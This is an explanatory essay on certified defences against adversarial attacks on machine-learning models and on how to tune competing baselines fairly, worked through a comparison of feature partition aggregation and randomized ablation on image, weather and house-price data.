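# Fair baselines for certified defences on datasets they were never tested on: tuning the competitor and reporting its best setting

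## What a certified defence promises and what must be set before it runs

A certified defence is a machine-learning method that supplies, with each prediction, a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change it. Researchers who propose a new defence usually compare it with an older one, the baseline or competitor, by running both on the same data. This is straightforward if the inventors of the older method published the settings they used on that data. Often they worked on other data, so the researchers have to choose the baseline's settings too, and a poor choice can make a mediocre new method look like an advance. Whether a choice is poor depends on what a certificate proves and which settings govern its size.

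### Attacks, and what a proof adds

The models learn from examples, each with features (such as the pixels of a picture or the columns of a table) and a correct answer. In classification the answer is one of a fixed list of classes, and in regression it is a number, such as a temperature or a house price.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on such models by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by changing a few pixels so that the model names the wrong object. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns something false. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, first to plant a pattern in the training data and later to add the same pattern to an input, which triggers the error.

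Any guarantee needs a unit for measuring the attack. For evasion, this may be the number of features the attacker alters or a distance that combines the changes over all pixels. For poisoning, it is often the number of training examples the attacker inserts or deletes. A guarantee against five altered features in an input gives no protection against five altered training examples.

Most defences are empirical, meaning that they withstood the known attacks their designers tried. A leading example is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked examples to the training data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a successful test shows only that one particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind. In 2025, NIST still described much of the progress against attacks as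 "empirical and limited in nature".

A certificate for a single prediction consists of a number r and a proof that no attack of size r or less, including any not yet invented, can change that prediction. The largest r that the method can prove is the prediction's certified robustness. This is a lower bound, so a larger attack may or may not succeed. A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, and a wrong prediction can have high certified robustness.

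### A certificate from counting votes

Many certified defences get their proof from a vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a simple example, a defence against poisoning that splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote on each test input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based on its content, so inserting or deleting one example changes one group and therefore at most one vote. (Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.) The same reasoning covers altered features if each model sees only its own group of features. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses this idea in the defence it proposes, feature partition aggregation (FPA).

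Suppose that eleven models vote on an input, eight for class A and three for class B. The gap is five votes. When the attacker turns one model from A to B, class A loses a vote and class B gains one, so the gap shrinks by two:

- no model turned: 8 to 3, a gap of five
- one turned: 7 to 4, a gap of three
- two turned: 6 to 5, a gap of one
- three turned: 5 to 6, and B wins

Changing two models' votes cannot change the result, but changing three can. If each unit of attack can change at most one model's vote, the certified robustness of this prediction is 2, which is half the vote gap, rounded down.

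Ties need a rule known in advance. Eleven models cannot tie between two classes, but they can when there is a third. If the vote is seven for A, three for B and one for C, turning two models from A to B makes it 5 to 5. Levine and Feizi award a tie to the class with the lower number. The certificate is therefore 2 if A has the lower number, because A still wins the tie, and 1 if B does, because two turned models are then enough for B to win. In general, the certificate is ⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋, where n_A and n_B are the votes for the winner and its closest rival, t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

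This arithmetic assumes that a single altered example can make a model predict anything at all. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption and argue that it is often too pessimistic, because one example can change a trained model only so much. A prediction may therefore be much more robust than its certificate guarantees.

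The same paper by Hammoudeh and Lowd extends the method to regression. A numeric prediction nearly always shifts a little under attack, so the certificate there guarantees that it stays within bounds the user has chosen, such as within 3°C of the true temperature. The ensemble reports the median of its estimates rather than the mean, because a single extreme estimate can shift the mean by any amount. With eleven estimates, the median is the sixth in order of size, so it stays at or below the upper bound as long as six estimates do. If eight estimates are at or below that bound, the attacker must push three above it to move the median out of bounds, so the certificate for the upper bound is 2, as in the vote of 8 to 3. The same count for the lower bound gives a second number, and the final certificate is the smaller of the two.

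### Certificates that can fail

The certificates above are deterministic because they rest on an exact count of eleven votes. Other defences take a vote over a collection too large to count. In the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, a single model classifies many copies of the same image, each with different random noise, and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction. The proof requires the share of all possible noisy copies that the model would assign to the winning class, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate this share from 100,000 copies. In their formula, they replace the estimate with a lower limit, set so that the true share lies below it with probability at most α. The certificate then holds with probability at least 1 − α.

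The allowed chance of a false certificate on each image, α, was set to 0.001. Over a test set of 10,000 images, smoothing could therefore issue up to ten false certificates on average. This chance comes from the defender's own random draw of noisy copies, so an attacker cannot raise it. The number of copies also limits the distance smoothing can certify, which is only about four times the noise level even when all 100,000 copies agree. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced randomized ablation (RA), which works on the same principle but hides most of the features in each copy instead of adding noise.

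A deterministic certificate is a stronger claim than a probabilistic one, although the difference matters little in practice when α is this small. An author can make more serious errors in the size of the certificates and in how many correct predictions receive one.

### Two scores for a whole test set

Comparing methods requires a summary over many predictions. The more detailed summary is certified accuracy at attack size r, which is the share of test cases that a method predicts correctly and certifies up to at least size r. For example, we might have five test cases, two classes and the eleven models from before.

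| Test case | Votes for the correct class | Votes for the wrong class | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | none (wrong prediction) |

At attack size 0, certified accuracy is ordinary accuracy, which is 80% (four of the five cases). It falls to 60% at size 1, 40% at size 2, 20% at sizes 3 and 4, and zero beyond that. Case 5 never counts because its answer is wrong, even though that answer has a margin of three votes and would withstand one turned model. Levine and Feizi note that under this kind of score the attacker can use the full budget separately on each test case, which is a harsher situation than one where a single poisoned training set must work against all of them.

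Median certified robustness summarises the curve in one number, the middle value of certified robustness over the test set, with wrong predictions counted as minus infinity. The five cases above, in order, are −∞, 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the median is 1. Now suppose that 21 models vote on the same five cases, choosing the correct class by 17 to 4, 16 to 5 and 14 to 7 in three of them and getting the other two wrong. The values are now −∞, −∞, 3, 5 and 6, so the median has tripled to 3 even though accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. One more wrong prediction would make the median minus infinity, since it is finite only if the method gets at least half of its cases right.

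### The two kinds of setting

Going from 11 models to 21 changes the robustness setting, a hyperparameter that the researcher fixes before training and that trades accuracy for larger certificates. In smoothing, this setting is the noise level, and in RA it is the number of features that stay visible.

When separately trained models vote, no certificate can exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires many models. But adding models leaves fewer training examples for each, which makes each model worse. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

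| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy | Median certified robustness (examples inserted or deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none (accuracy below 50%) |

Adding models slightly lowers accuracy and raises the median on MNIST, but lowers both on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 model falls from 56% with 50 groups to 35% with 250 and 23% with 1,000, so wrong votes narrow the gap faster than new models can widen it. Someone who had seen only the MNIST results would have changed the setting in the wrong direction on CIFAR-10.

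The best value also varies within a dataset, depending on the size of attack that matters. With 50 models, no certificate can exceed 25, so certifying against attacks of size 30 requires a larger ensemble, whatever its effect on the median. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For attacks up to a distance of 0.5, their best noise level was 0.25, which gave 49% certified accuracy and 67% ordinary accuracy. For attacks up to a distance of 3, it was 1.00, which gave 12% and 44%.

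The other kind, training settings, affects how well a model learns. These settings are the learning rate (how large a step the model takes at each correction), the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the type of model. They have no built-in trade-off. A better learning rate tends to raise both accuracy and the certificates, because more models then vote correctly and by wider margins.

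The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, however, holds whatever training settings the developer chose, and so does the vote-count argument above. This makes bad settings hard to notice. If a poor learning rate makes two of the eight correct models in the first example wrong, the vote becomes 6 to 5 and the certificate shrinks from 2 to 0. The new certificate is still valid, and nothing in the output shows that better settings would have given a larger one.

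The two kinds of setting also interact. In smoothing, the developer trains the model on images with the same noise level that the vote will use, so changing that level requires retraining. The interaction is more striking in a second version of Levine and Feizi's defence, which guards only against false labels and lets every model learn from all the training images without their labels. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, the average single model then reached 76% accuracy, and the median certificate rose with the number of models, from 25 to 124 to 392 false labels. These figures are for a different attack and cannot be compared directly with those in the table, but the trend has reversed, and the large ensemble becomes the better choice once the models learn well enough.

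### Choosing both on new data

To choose settings, researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the models on the training data, compare settings by their scores on the validation data, and measure the chosen version once on the test data, which they have not used until then. They need separate test data because the best of several scores is partly due to luck. If they choose settings by their scores on the test data, the reported score includes that luck. A certified defence's individual certificates remain valid even then, since the proofs do not depend on how the settings were chosen, but new cases will receive certificates less often than the reported score suggests.

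The inventors of a defence go through this process for their own datasets and publish the resulting settings. Levine and Feizi did so for RA on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Someone who later wants to run such a method on a table of measurements has no published settings to copy. The robustness setting does not carry over, because keeping 45 of 784 pixels has no obvious equivalent in a table with a hundred-odd columns of unequal importance. Training settings also tend to need changing, sometimes even between image datasets. For the digits in their poisoning work, Levine and Feizi reused training settings from an earlier paper but had to turn off random mirroring, because a mirrored digit is not a valid digit.

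So the later author must pick both kinds of setting for a competitor whose defeat would help the new paper. Even an honest author can get this wrong. The most familiar failure is the under-tuned baseline, a competitor run with settings clearly worse than a modest search would find. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the older method has a median of 5 with 250 models and 9 with 50, so a new poisoning defence with a median of 7 would win or lose depending only on how many models the older method was given.

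If a baseline's settings are over-tuned to the test data, its score overstates how well it would do on new data, and a properly tuned new method may falsely appear worse. If an author over-tunes the new method instead and tunes the baseline properly, the new method may falsely appear better.

Uneven tuning effort is harder to see, because each score may be sound on its own. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings tried, or the computing time or labour spent choosing among them. An author may have tried hundreds of settings while developing the new method, but only five for the competitor. Part of the difference between the two scores then reflects the difference in effort, and readers cannot tell how large that part is from a table that lists only the scores.

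## A worked case: an image defence tried on weather and house-price data

Hammoudeh and Lowd faced these choices when they compared their own defence, feature partition aggregation (FPA), with randomized ablation (RA). Their 2024 AAAI paper covers four datasets. Two are the image collections CIFAR-10 and MNIST, on which Levine and Feizi had developed RA. The other two are tables, on which RA had not been tested.

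One table, Weather, has about three million training rows with 128 features, such as the date, latitude and longitude. The task is to predict the ground temperature to within 3°C. The other, Ames, holds house sales from Ames, Iowa, with 2,637 training rows and 352 features, such as floor area. The task is to predict the sale price to within 15%.

Both defences guard against an attacker who alters a few features by any amount, and both predict by vote. They collect the votes differently, which determines how many votes one altered feature can change.

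### How randomized ablation works

RA uses one model and shows it many partial copies of the same input. The defender first fixes e, the number of features that stay visible out of d. Each prediction then takes four steps:

1. Draw e of the d features at random and hide the rest.
2. Run the model on this copy and record its answer as a vote.
3. Repeat with fresh draws, up to 100,000 times in the experiments of Hammoudeh and Lowd.
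4. Take the most frequent answer as the prediction.

The model must distinguish a hidden feature from a real value. Levine and Feizi encode a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. They also train the model on partial copies with the same e, so it learns to work from fragments.

The certificate comes from counting the copies that an attack can reach. Suppose that the attacker alters ρ features. A copy that hides all of them looks the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. There are C(d, e) ways to choose e features out of d, and C(d − ρ, e) of these avoid every altered feature. The probability that a copy shows at least one altered feature is therefore

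Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, e) / C(d, e).

With d = 128 features, as in Weather, and e = 20 of them shown in each copy, one altered feature is visible in 20/128 of the copies, or 15.6%. With two altered features, the chance that a copy shows neither is (108/128) × (107/127), or 71.1%, so the attack reaches 28.9% of the copies. In the worst case, it changes the vote of every copy it reaches. The winning answer is safe if its share of the votes would still be above one half after losing Δ, the share of copies the attack reaches.

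| Altered features | Copies that show at least one | Share of votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | more than 65.6% |
| 2 | 28.9% | more than 78.9% |
| 3 | 40.2% | more than 90.2% |
| 4 | 49.8% | more than 99.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% | impossible |

No prediction can have a certificate above 4 at this setting, however good the model is. A larger e gives each vote more information but exposes more copies to the attack. At e = 45, one altered feature is visible in 35.2% of the copies and two in 58.1%, so no certificate can exceed 1.

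Like randomized smoothing, RA carries a small risk of a false certificate. Levine and Feizi accepted a 5% risk per image, which Hammoudeh and Lowd lowered to 0.01% to bring RA closer to the exact guarantees of FPA.

With ten classes, requiring more than half of the votes is stricter than necessary, because a class with 45% is well ahead if its closest rival has 10%. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, require only that the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ, since the attack can take at most Δ from one and give it to the other. They prove that no larger certificate is possible without further assumptions about the model. Levine and Feizi had derived almost the same condition but used the stricter majority rule in their experiments. Hammoudeh and Lowd ran both versions. On CIFAR-10 with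 e = 15, the median certificate was 3 with the original version and 10 with the improved one.

### How feature partition aggregation works

FPA splits the features into T separate groups and trains one model on each. Each model uses only its own group, in both training and prediction, so altering one feature can change at most one of the T votes. The certificate is therefore half the vote gap, rounded down, as in Levine and Feizi's defence against poisoning, which splits the training table by rows instead of columns.

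Because the groups also apply during training, FPA's guarantee covers an attacker who alters a feature in every training row as well as in the input. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network where each sensor supplies one column of the table, so whoever controls a sensor controls its whole column. RA's certificates cover changes to the input only. FPA also takes far less compute, since it needs T model runs per prediction. On Weather, certifying one prediction took 0.1 milliseconds with FPA and about 0.3 seconds with RA.

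For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each model's pixels evenly across the picture instead of drawing them at random, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points. They also replaced the simple vote, where a model that votes for a third class does nothing to protect the winner. Their version adds a run-off between the two leading classes, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

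The two defences are easiest to compare when each vote uses the same number of features, which happens when T is about d/e. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the fairest pairing. On Weather, 21 FPA models see about six features each, and one altered feature can change one vote in 21, or 4.8%. In RA with e = 6, one altered feature appears in 6/128 of the copies, or 4.7%. An attack therefore does almost the same damage to both votes, so the method whose models predict better gets the larger certificates. FPA has an advantage because each of its models specialises in one fixed group, while RA's single model must handle any of 5.4 billion combinations of six features. Anything else that weakens RA's model, such as a poor learning rate, would affect the scores in the same way.

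### From a vote between classes to a temperature

Both defences certify votes between classes, but Weather and Ames require numeric predictions. In their earlier paper on poisoning attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd handled this by predicting the median of the estimates. Marking each estimate as above or below a bound makes this useful for any voting defence. With an odd number of estimates, the median lies below the bound exactly when most of the estimates do. Pushing the median past the bound therefore means changing the winner of a vote between two labels, so an existing certificate for classification applies unchanged.

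Suppose the true temperature is 15°C, so the prediction must stay between 12°C and 18°C. Five models estimate 11°C, 13°C, 14°C, 16°C and 17°C, which gives a median of 14°C.

- Upper bound: all five estimates are at or below 18, so the vote is 5 to 0. Half the gap, rounded down, is 2.
- Lower bound: four estimates are at or above 12 and one is below, so the vote is 4 to 1. Half the gap, rounded down, is 1.

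The certificate is the smaller number, 1. Changing 13 to 0 leaves the median at 14. Changing both 13 and 14 to 0 gives 0, 0, 11, 16 and 17, whose median, 11, is out of bounds.

RA uses shares of copies instead of counts. With d = 128 and e = 20, suppose 80% of the copies give an estimate of 18°C or less and 70% give one of 12°C or more. The table above shows that 80% is enough for two altered features and 70% for one, so the certificate is again 1. A tolerance wider than 3°C would give larger certificates for both methods.

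The only change to RA itself is that its model now produces a number instead of a class.

### How they tuned the competitor

On the image datasets, Hammoudeh and Lowd ran Levine and Feizi's published training code with its learning rate, optimiser and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The published settings for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 are 400 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the first half and 0.001 for the second.

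They had no recipe to follow for Weather and Ames, so they tuned RA by hand. They tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and "numerous different settings" for the number of epochs, then reported the best-performing settings "to ensure a strong baseline". The appendix describes this in only three sentences, but that is enough to show that they did not simply run the image settings on the tabular data and report a failure.

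They list the score of nearly every value they tried for the robustness settings. On each dataset, they list at least as many values for RA as for FPA: 19 against 16 on CIFAR-10, 20 against 16 on MNIST, 15 against 12 on Weather, and 11 each on Ames. For the image datasets, they left out some values of T that did especially badly, such as multiples of the picture's width, so they tried somewhat more values for FPA than these counts show.

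Searching over e also mattered, because the improved certificate works best with different values from the original. Levine and Feizi got their best CIFAR-10 median with 50 or 75 visible pixels. With the improved certificate, 75 pixels give a median of 7 and 50 give 8, while 10 to 15 give 10. On MNIST, their chosen value of 45 gives 8, and 25 gives 10. If Hammoudeh and Lowd had copied e along with the learning rate, their competitor's median would have been at least two pixels lower on each dataset.

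### The scores

FPA had the higher median certified robustness on all four datasets. The figures in brackets are ordinary accuracy at the same setting.

| Dataset | FPA | Improved RA | Original RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (62.4%) | 10 (64.7%) | 7 |
| MNIST | 12 (87.2%) | 10 (93.1%) | 8 |
| Weather | 4 (76.1%) | 1 (75.2%) | 0 |
| Ames | 3 (65.5%) | 1 (67.2%) | 1 |

On MNIST, certifying the two extra pixels lowered FPA's accuracy by nearly six points. But with fewer models, FPA would have been more accurate than RA at RA's median. At a median of 10, FPA reached 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

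Some of FPA's lead on images comes from the run-off. With a simple vote, FPA's median is 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, where RA's is higher, at 10. Comparing FPA only with the original RA would have made FPA's lead look much larger, so running the improved version made the comparison fairer to RA.

At e = 20, the original version of RA certifies 45.1% of the Weather cases against one altered feature, and the improved version certifies 56.7%. This gap is odd because the two certificates should nearly coincide when there are only two labels. The runner-up then has all the votes that the winner lacks, so leading by more than 2Δ is the same condition as having a vote share above one half plus Δ. Something else must have differed in how Hammoudeh and Lowd ran the two versions.

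The Ames result, a median of 3 for FPA against 1 for RA, is much closer than it looks. The test set has 293 houses, so a median of 3 requires correct predictions with certificates of at least 3 for 147 of them. FPA reached exactly 147 (50.17%). RA needed 147 at attack size 2 for a median of 2, and at e = 40 it reached 145 (49.49%). With one house fewer for FPA and two more for RA, both medians would have been 2.

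On Weather, FPA also only just reached its median of 4, certifying 50.01% of the cases at that size. A different random grouping of the features could easily have lowered the median to 3. When Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the experiment with ten different groupings of the Weather features, for an ensemble of 11 models, the share certified at size 4 had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. RA was further from reaching a median of 2, certifying at most 46.2% of the cases at that size, so FPA would still have had a clear lead.

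### Rerunning the competitor on its home ground

If a competitor does badly on new data, the cause may be the method, its settings or a mistake in running it. Rerunning it on the original data helps to rule out a mistake, because the expected result is already known.

When Hammoudeh and Lowd ran the original version of RA, its best medians were 7 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on MNIST, the same as Levine and Feizi had published. The results for less successful settings also agree closely. Both papers give results for the same six values of e on CIFAR-10, and all six medians match, with accuracies that differ by less than one percentage point. Of the 20 medians for MNIST, 16 match, and the other four are one pixel higher in the rerun.

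Hammoudeh and Lowd used a stricter limit on false certificates and more copies per image than Levine and Feizi did. This probably made little difference, because Levine and Feizi's medians stayed the same when they repeated their certification on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% risk of a false certificate.

If the rerun had given 5 on CIFAR-10 instead of matching, readers would have had reason to suspect a bug, and RA's low scores on the tables would have meant very little. A successful match shows that the published training code and the certification step work. It doesn't test the parts that were new for the tables, namely the encoding of hidden columns, the linear model, the step from classes to numbers and the hand-picked learning rate.

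### Boosted trees against linear models

The two methods also used different types of model on the tabular datasets. FPA used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tend to do very well on tabular data. RA used linear models, which predict a weighted sum of the features.

Hammoudeh and Lowd say that RA's training generally rules out trees because it requires a model that learns in small steps from partial copies. This may be too strict, since some boosted-tree software, including the package they used, accepts missing values. In principle, one could train it on a table enlarged with many partly hidden copies of each row. This would take a lot of computation with three million rows but would be quite feasible with the 2,637 rows of Ames.

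To separate the effect of the trees from that of the defence, they also ran FPA with linear models. Its best medians fell from 4 to 3 on Weather and from 3 to 2 on Ames, while RA's was 1 on both. At those settings, linear FPA was also slightly more accurate on Weather (76.2% against 75.2%) and slightly less accurate on Ames (66.6% against 67.2%, a difference of two houses). Trees therefore explain only part of FPA's lead, although on Ames the rest depends on a handful of houses.

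This check gives both methods the same type of model, but it may still be unfair to RA, because a linear model suits FPA better. Suppose two columns measure nearly the same thing. A model given both should put about half the weight on each, while a model given only one should put the full weight on it. A linear model in FPA can learn the right weights for its group because its visible columns never change, whereas in RA they change with every copy, so the model has to use one compromise set of weights for all the copies.

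The scores are consistent with this. When each vote uses about six Weather features, linear FPA predicts 67.1% of the cases correctly and linear RA 47.3%. RA's learning rate and number of epochs could also contribute to that gap, but I don't expect them to explain most of it. The usual ways of fitting a linear model have a single best solution, and training with a sensible learning rate approaches it given enough epochs.

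A neural network could adjust its weights to whichever columns are visible, and Levine and Feizi designed RA for neural networks. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and larger ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Hammoudeh and Lowd report no results for RA with a neural network on Weather or Ames, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

Their other results at least show how much better it would have to be. On Weather, RA certified at best 41.2% of cases at attack size 3, so it would need about nine more percentage points to reach a median of 3, level with linear FPA. FPA with 21 models also gained nine points in ordinary accuracy when it moved from linear models to trees. Ordinary accuracy is a different measure, but a gain of that size seems possible for RA. Matching the median of 4 that FPA reached with trees would take about 14 points, which looks much harder.

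A network is less likely to help on Ames, because a single linear model using every feature predicts slightly better than boosted trees (89.3% against 88.1%), and 2,637 rows are few for training a network. However, two more houses would be enough to raise RA's median to 2.

A network would also have made tuning more important, because it has more settings than a linear model and can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Levine and Feizi were surprised that their CIFAR-10 network memorised its training images even though it had seen only random fragments of them. With 50 visible pixels, it classified 96.6% of the training fragments correctly, compared with 68.3% of the test fragments. Three learning rates might be far too few for a network, even if they are enough for a linear model.

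### Gaps in the tuning record

Hammoudeh and Lowd do not say which data they used to choose RA's learning rate and number of epochs for the tabular datasets. If they used the test data, RA's scores are somewhat too high, which would favour the competitor. This would matter most on a small test set like that of Ames.

They also do not say how many epoch counts they mean by "numerous", or which learning rate worked best. If it was 0.001, they had tried a larger and a smaller value and both were worse. If it was 0.01 or 0.0001, the best value may lie outside the range they tried, and a fourth run could have improved the baseline. It is also unclear whether they repeated the search for each value of e, though a model given six columns may need different training from one given sixty.

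Their record for FPA has the opposite gap. They list the final training settings of its models in detail, including the number and depth of the trees, but not how they chose them. The penalty in the linear models for Ames, 4.15 × 10⁻⁵, almost certainly came from a search. They say that FPA used the same training settings for every T and could have done better with separate ones. This suggests that they didn't tune their own method to the limit, but it gives no figure to compare with RA's three learning rates. FPA also benefited from design choices, such as the run-off and the even spacing of pixels, and the effort behind those is even harder to measure.

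According to the main text, Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned the robustness settings T and e on validation data when they optimised the median, but their appendix lists a validation split of 5% for MNIST and "N/A" for CIFAR-10. They may have set aside CIFAR-10 images without saying so in the appendix, or they may have chosen T and e for that dataset by the test scores. On all four datasets, the T behind FPA's headline median is also the only value that gives the highest median on the test data. This could have happened whether they chose T on good validation data or on the test data itself.

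## Running the competitor with its published or default settings

Most of the doubts about how Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned RA concern choices they made themselves, such as which learning rates to try and which data to evaluate them on. An author can avoid most such choices by running the competitor with its published settings or its software's defaults and reporting whatever score results.

### The case for leaving the recipe alone

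Levine and Feizi published a proof together with network designs, a training schedule and specific numbers of visible pixels, and they used all of these to get their reported certificates. On this view, the method includes all of them, so someone who changes the learning rate is testing a variant that Levine and Feizi never proposed.

Keeping the published recipe also prevents later authors from weakening the competitor through their own tuning. Someone tuning by hand can unintentionally stop too early or search the wrong range. Readers will rarely notice this, but they can easily check whether an author used the published values. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, add that there is no reason to expect typical researchers to be especially good at choosing settings.

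Many users never tune. *High Per Parameter* (Sipper, 2022) quotes a review of the field that calls it "common practice" to leave settings at their software defaults when no earlier experience suggests better ones. These users will get the default score. If a method needs an expert and a week of computing for every new dataset, a comparison between two expertly tuned methods hides that drawback. The drawback matters more for certified defences because an inexperienced user gets no obvious sign that a setting is bad.

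The effort of tuning can justify running the competitor with its default settings only if the new method also runs with its defaults. But the author has often adjusted the new method for months on the datasets in the comparison, so its "defaults" may already be tuned to them. A comparison of defaults is fair only if the author fixed the new method's defaults before looking at the new data.

### How much tuning usually gains

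If tuning rarely changed a score by much, leaving the competitor untuned would do little harm. The largest study supporting this view is Sipper's, from July 2022. He compared tuned and default versions of 13 classification algorithms on 144 datasets and 13 regression algorithms on 106 datasets, for a total of 28,857,600 runs. In each comparison, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of settings on the training data, and Sipper then measured the percentage improvement over the defaults on separate test data. He repeated this up to 30 times for each algorithm and dataset.

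The median improvement in accuracy was zero for eight of the 13 classifiers and below 2% for the other five. Regression varied more. The table gives some of the results, using accuracy for classification and R² (the share of the variation in the answers that a model explains) for regression.

| Algorithm | Task | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | classification | 0.0% | 1.5% |
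| Random forest | classification | 0.0% | 153.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Linear model trained in small steps | regression | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | regression | 25.1% | 86.4% |
| Passive-aggressive regression | regression | 71.6% | 180.7% |

The random forest's median gain from tuning is zero, but its mean gain is enormous because its defaults did very badly in a few cases. These gains are relative, so raising accuracy from 1% to 50% counts as 4,900%. Sipper concludes that large gains are unusual for most algorithms but that defaults sometimes fail, and still advises "a modicum of tuning". An author who runs a competitor on a new dataset cannot know in advance whether its defaults will do badly there.

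His results are also weak evidence about RA on tabular data. The closest match in the table is the linear model trained in small steps, but Sipper tuned only the type and strength of its penalty on large weights. He left its learning rate at the default, while Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned the learning rate as one of two training settings for RA. He also excluded datasets with more than 100 features, while Weather has 128 and Ames 352. The defaults he tested come from widely used software whose developers chose them to work on many datasets, whereas the published settings of a research defence usually come from two or three datasets.

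The work of Kasimbeg and colleagues is closer to this situation, because they tested recent research methods with the settings their inventors had supplied. The methods were seven optimisers (procedures for training neural networks) designed to remove the need to choose a learning rate. The researchers ran them on eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation, each with a target score. Only one optimiser reached any target, and only on one task.

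They then looked for better defaults. They set aside two of the seven optimisers that closely resembled others. For each of the other five, they tried 200 combinations of the remaining settings and looked for one that did well on all eight tasks. They extended the search for the best two, Prodigy and Mechanic, which then reached five and four targets respectively. Prodigy's translation score rose from 0.57 to 28.81, against a target of 30.85. After the same kind of search, two standard optimisers, AdamW and NadamW, reached four and five targets respectively and stayed slightly ahead in the overall score (0.498 and 0.480, against 0.477 and 0.469).

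Prodigy would have looked useless for translation if the comparison had used its inventors' defaults. Part of the improvement came from a schedule that changes the learning rate during training, which the runs with the inventors' defaults lacked. Kasimbeg and colleagues also chose and scored the new defaults on the same eight tasks, so we don't know how well they would work on other tasks. Schedule-Free Adam, a newer optimiser that needs no such schedule, reached seven of the eight targets with one fixed configuration. Good general-purpose defaults therefore seem possible, but someone has to search for them across many tasks, and published defaults often don't come from such a search.

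Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline can mislead in either direction. An untuned method looks worse than it should when compared with a standard optimiser tuned separately for each task, and better than it should when compared with one left at library defaults. They gave each side one configuration for all tasks, chosen with the same amount of searching.

### Using the inventors' own trained models

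If a later author tests on data that a defence's inventors also used, the author can run the inventors' trained models instead of just copying their settings. Cohen and colleagues did this when they compared randomized smoothing with three older approaches, by Wong and colleagues, Tsuzuku and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. For each approach, they used the inventors' own networks and code for computing certificates. They included three networks with different robustness settings for the strongest competitor, Wong and colleagues' approach, and smoothing with a large network beat all three of those networks at every attack size.

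Cohen and colleagues also prepared the images the way each competitor's networks required. Wong and colleagues had subtracted a constant from each colour channel and divided the result by 0.225. The subtraction leaves distances between images unchanged, but the division makes them about 4.4 times as large. If Cohen and colleagues had measured their own certificates on the original images and the competitor's on the rescaled ones, the competitor's would have looked more than four times too large. They avoided this by also rescaling the images for their own method, before applying smoothing.

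A released model can understate how well its method works. The network from Zhang and colleagues had seven layers, while the one Cohen and colleagues used for smoothing had 20, so size may explain part of the difference in results. For the comparison with Wong and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues also ran smoothing on the competitor's small architecture, and smoothing still did better at all but the smallest attack sizes.

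This approach is fair to the competitor because its inventors trained the model and had every reason to do it well. But it only works on datasets for which they released a model. Cohen and colleagues made these comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where such models existed. No one had released an RA model for Weather or Ames.

### What happens when the setting is copied to a table

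Without a released model, the later author has only the recipe to follow, and RA's recipe cannot run on a table unchanged. Its networks use patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the columns of a table have no comparable arrangement, so the later author must at least replace the model. Copying the number of visible features, e, looks easier, but doing so can make certification impossible.

On CIFAR-10, which has d = 1,024 pixels per image, e = 75 was one of the best settings that Levine and Feizi found. A single altered pixel appears in 75/1,024 of the partial copies, or 7.3%. Weather has only 128 columns, so with the same e, a single altered column appears in 75/128 of the partial copies, or 58.6%.

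Even if every copy votes for the correct answer, an attack on one column can change 58.6% of the votes, so the correct answer may keep only 41.4% and lose. The improved certificate of Jia and colleagues does not help, because it requires a lead of more than twice 58.6%, or 117 percentage points, and no lead can exceed 100. Every correct prediction therefore has a certified robustness of 0. In general, RA can certify against one altered feature only if e is less than half of d, so on Weather e can be at most 63.

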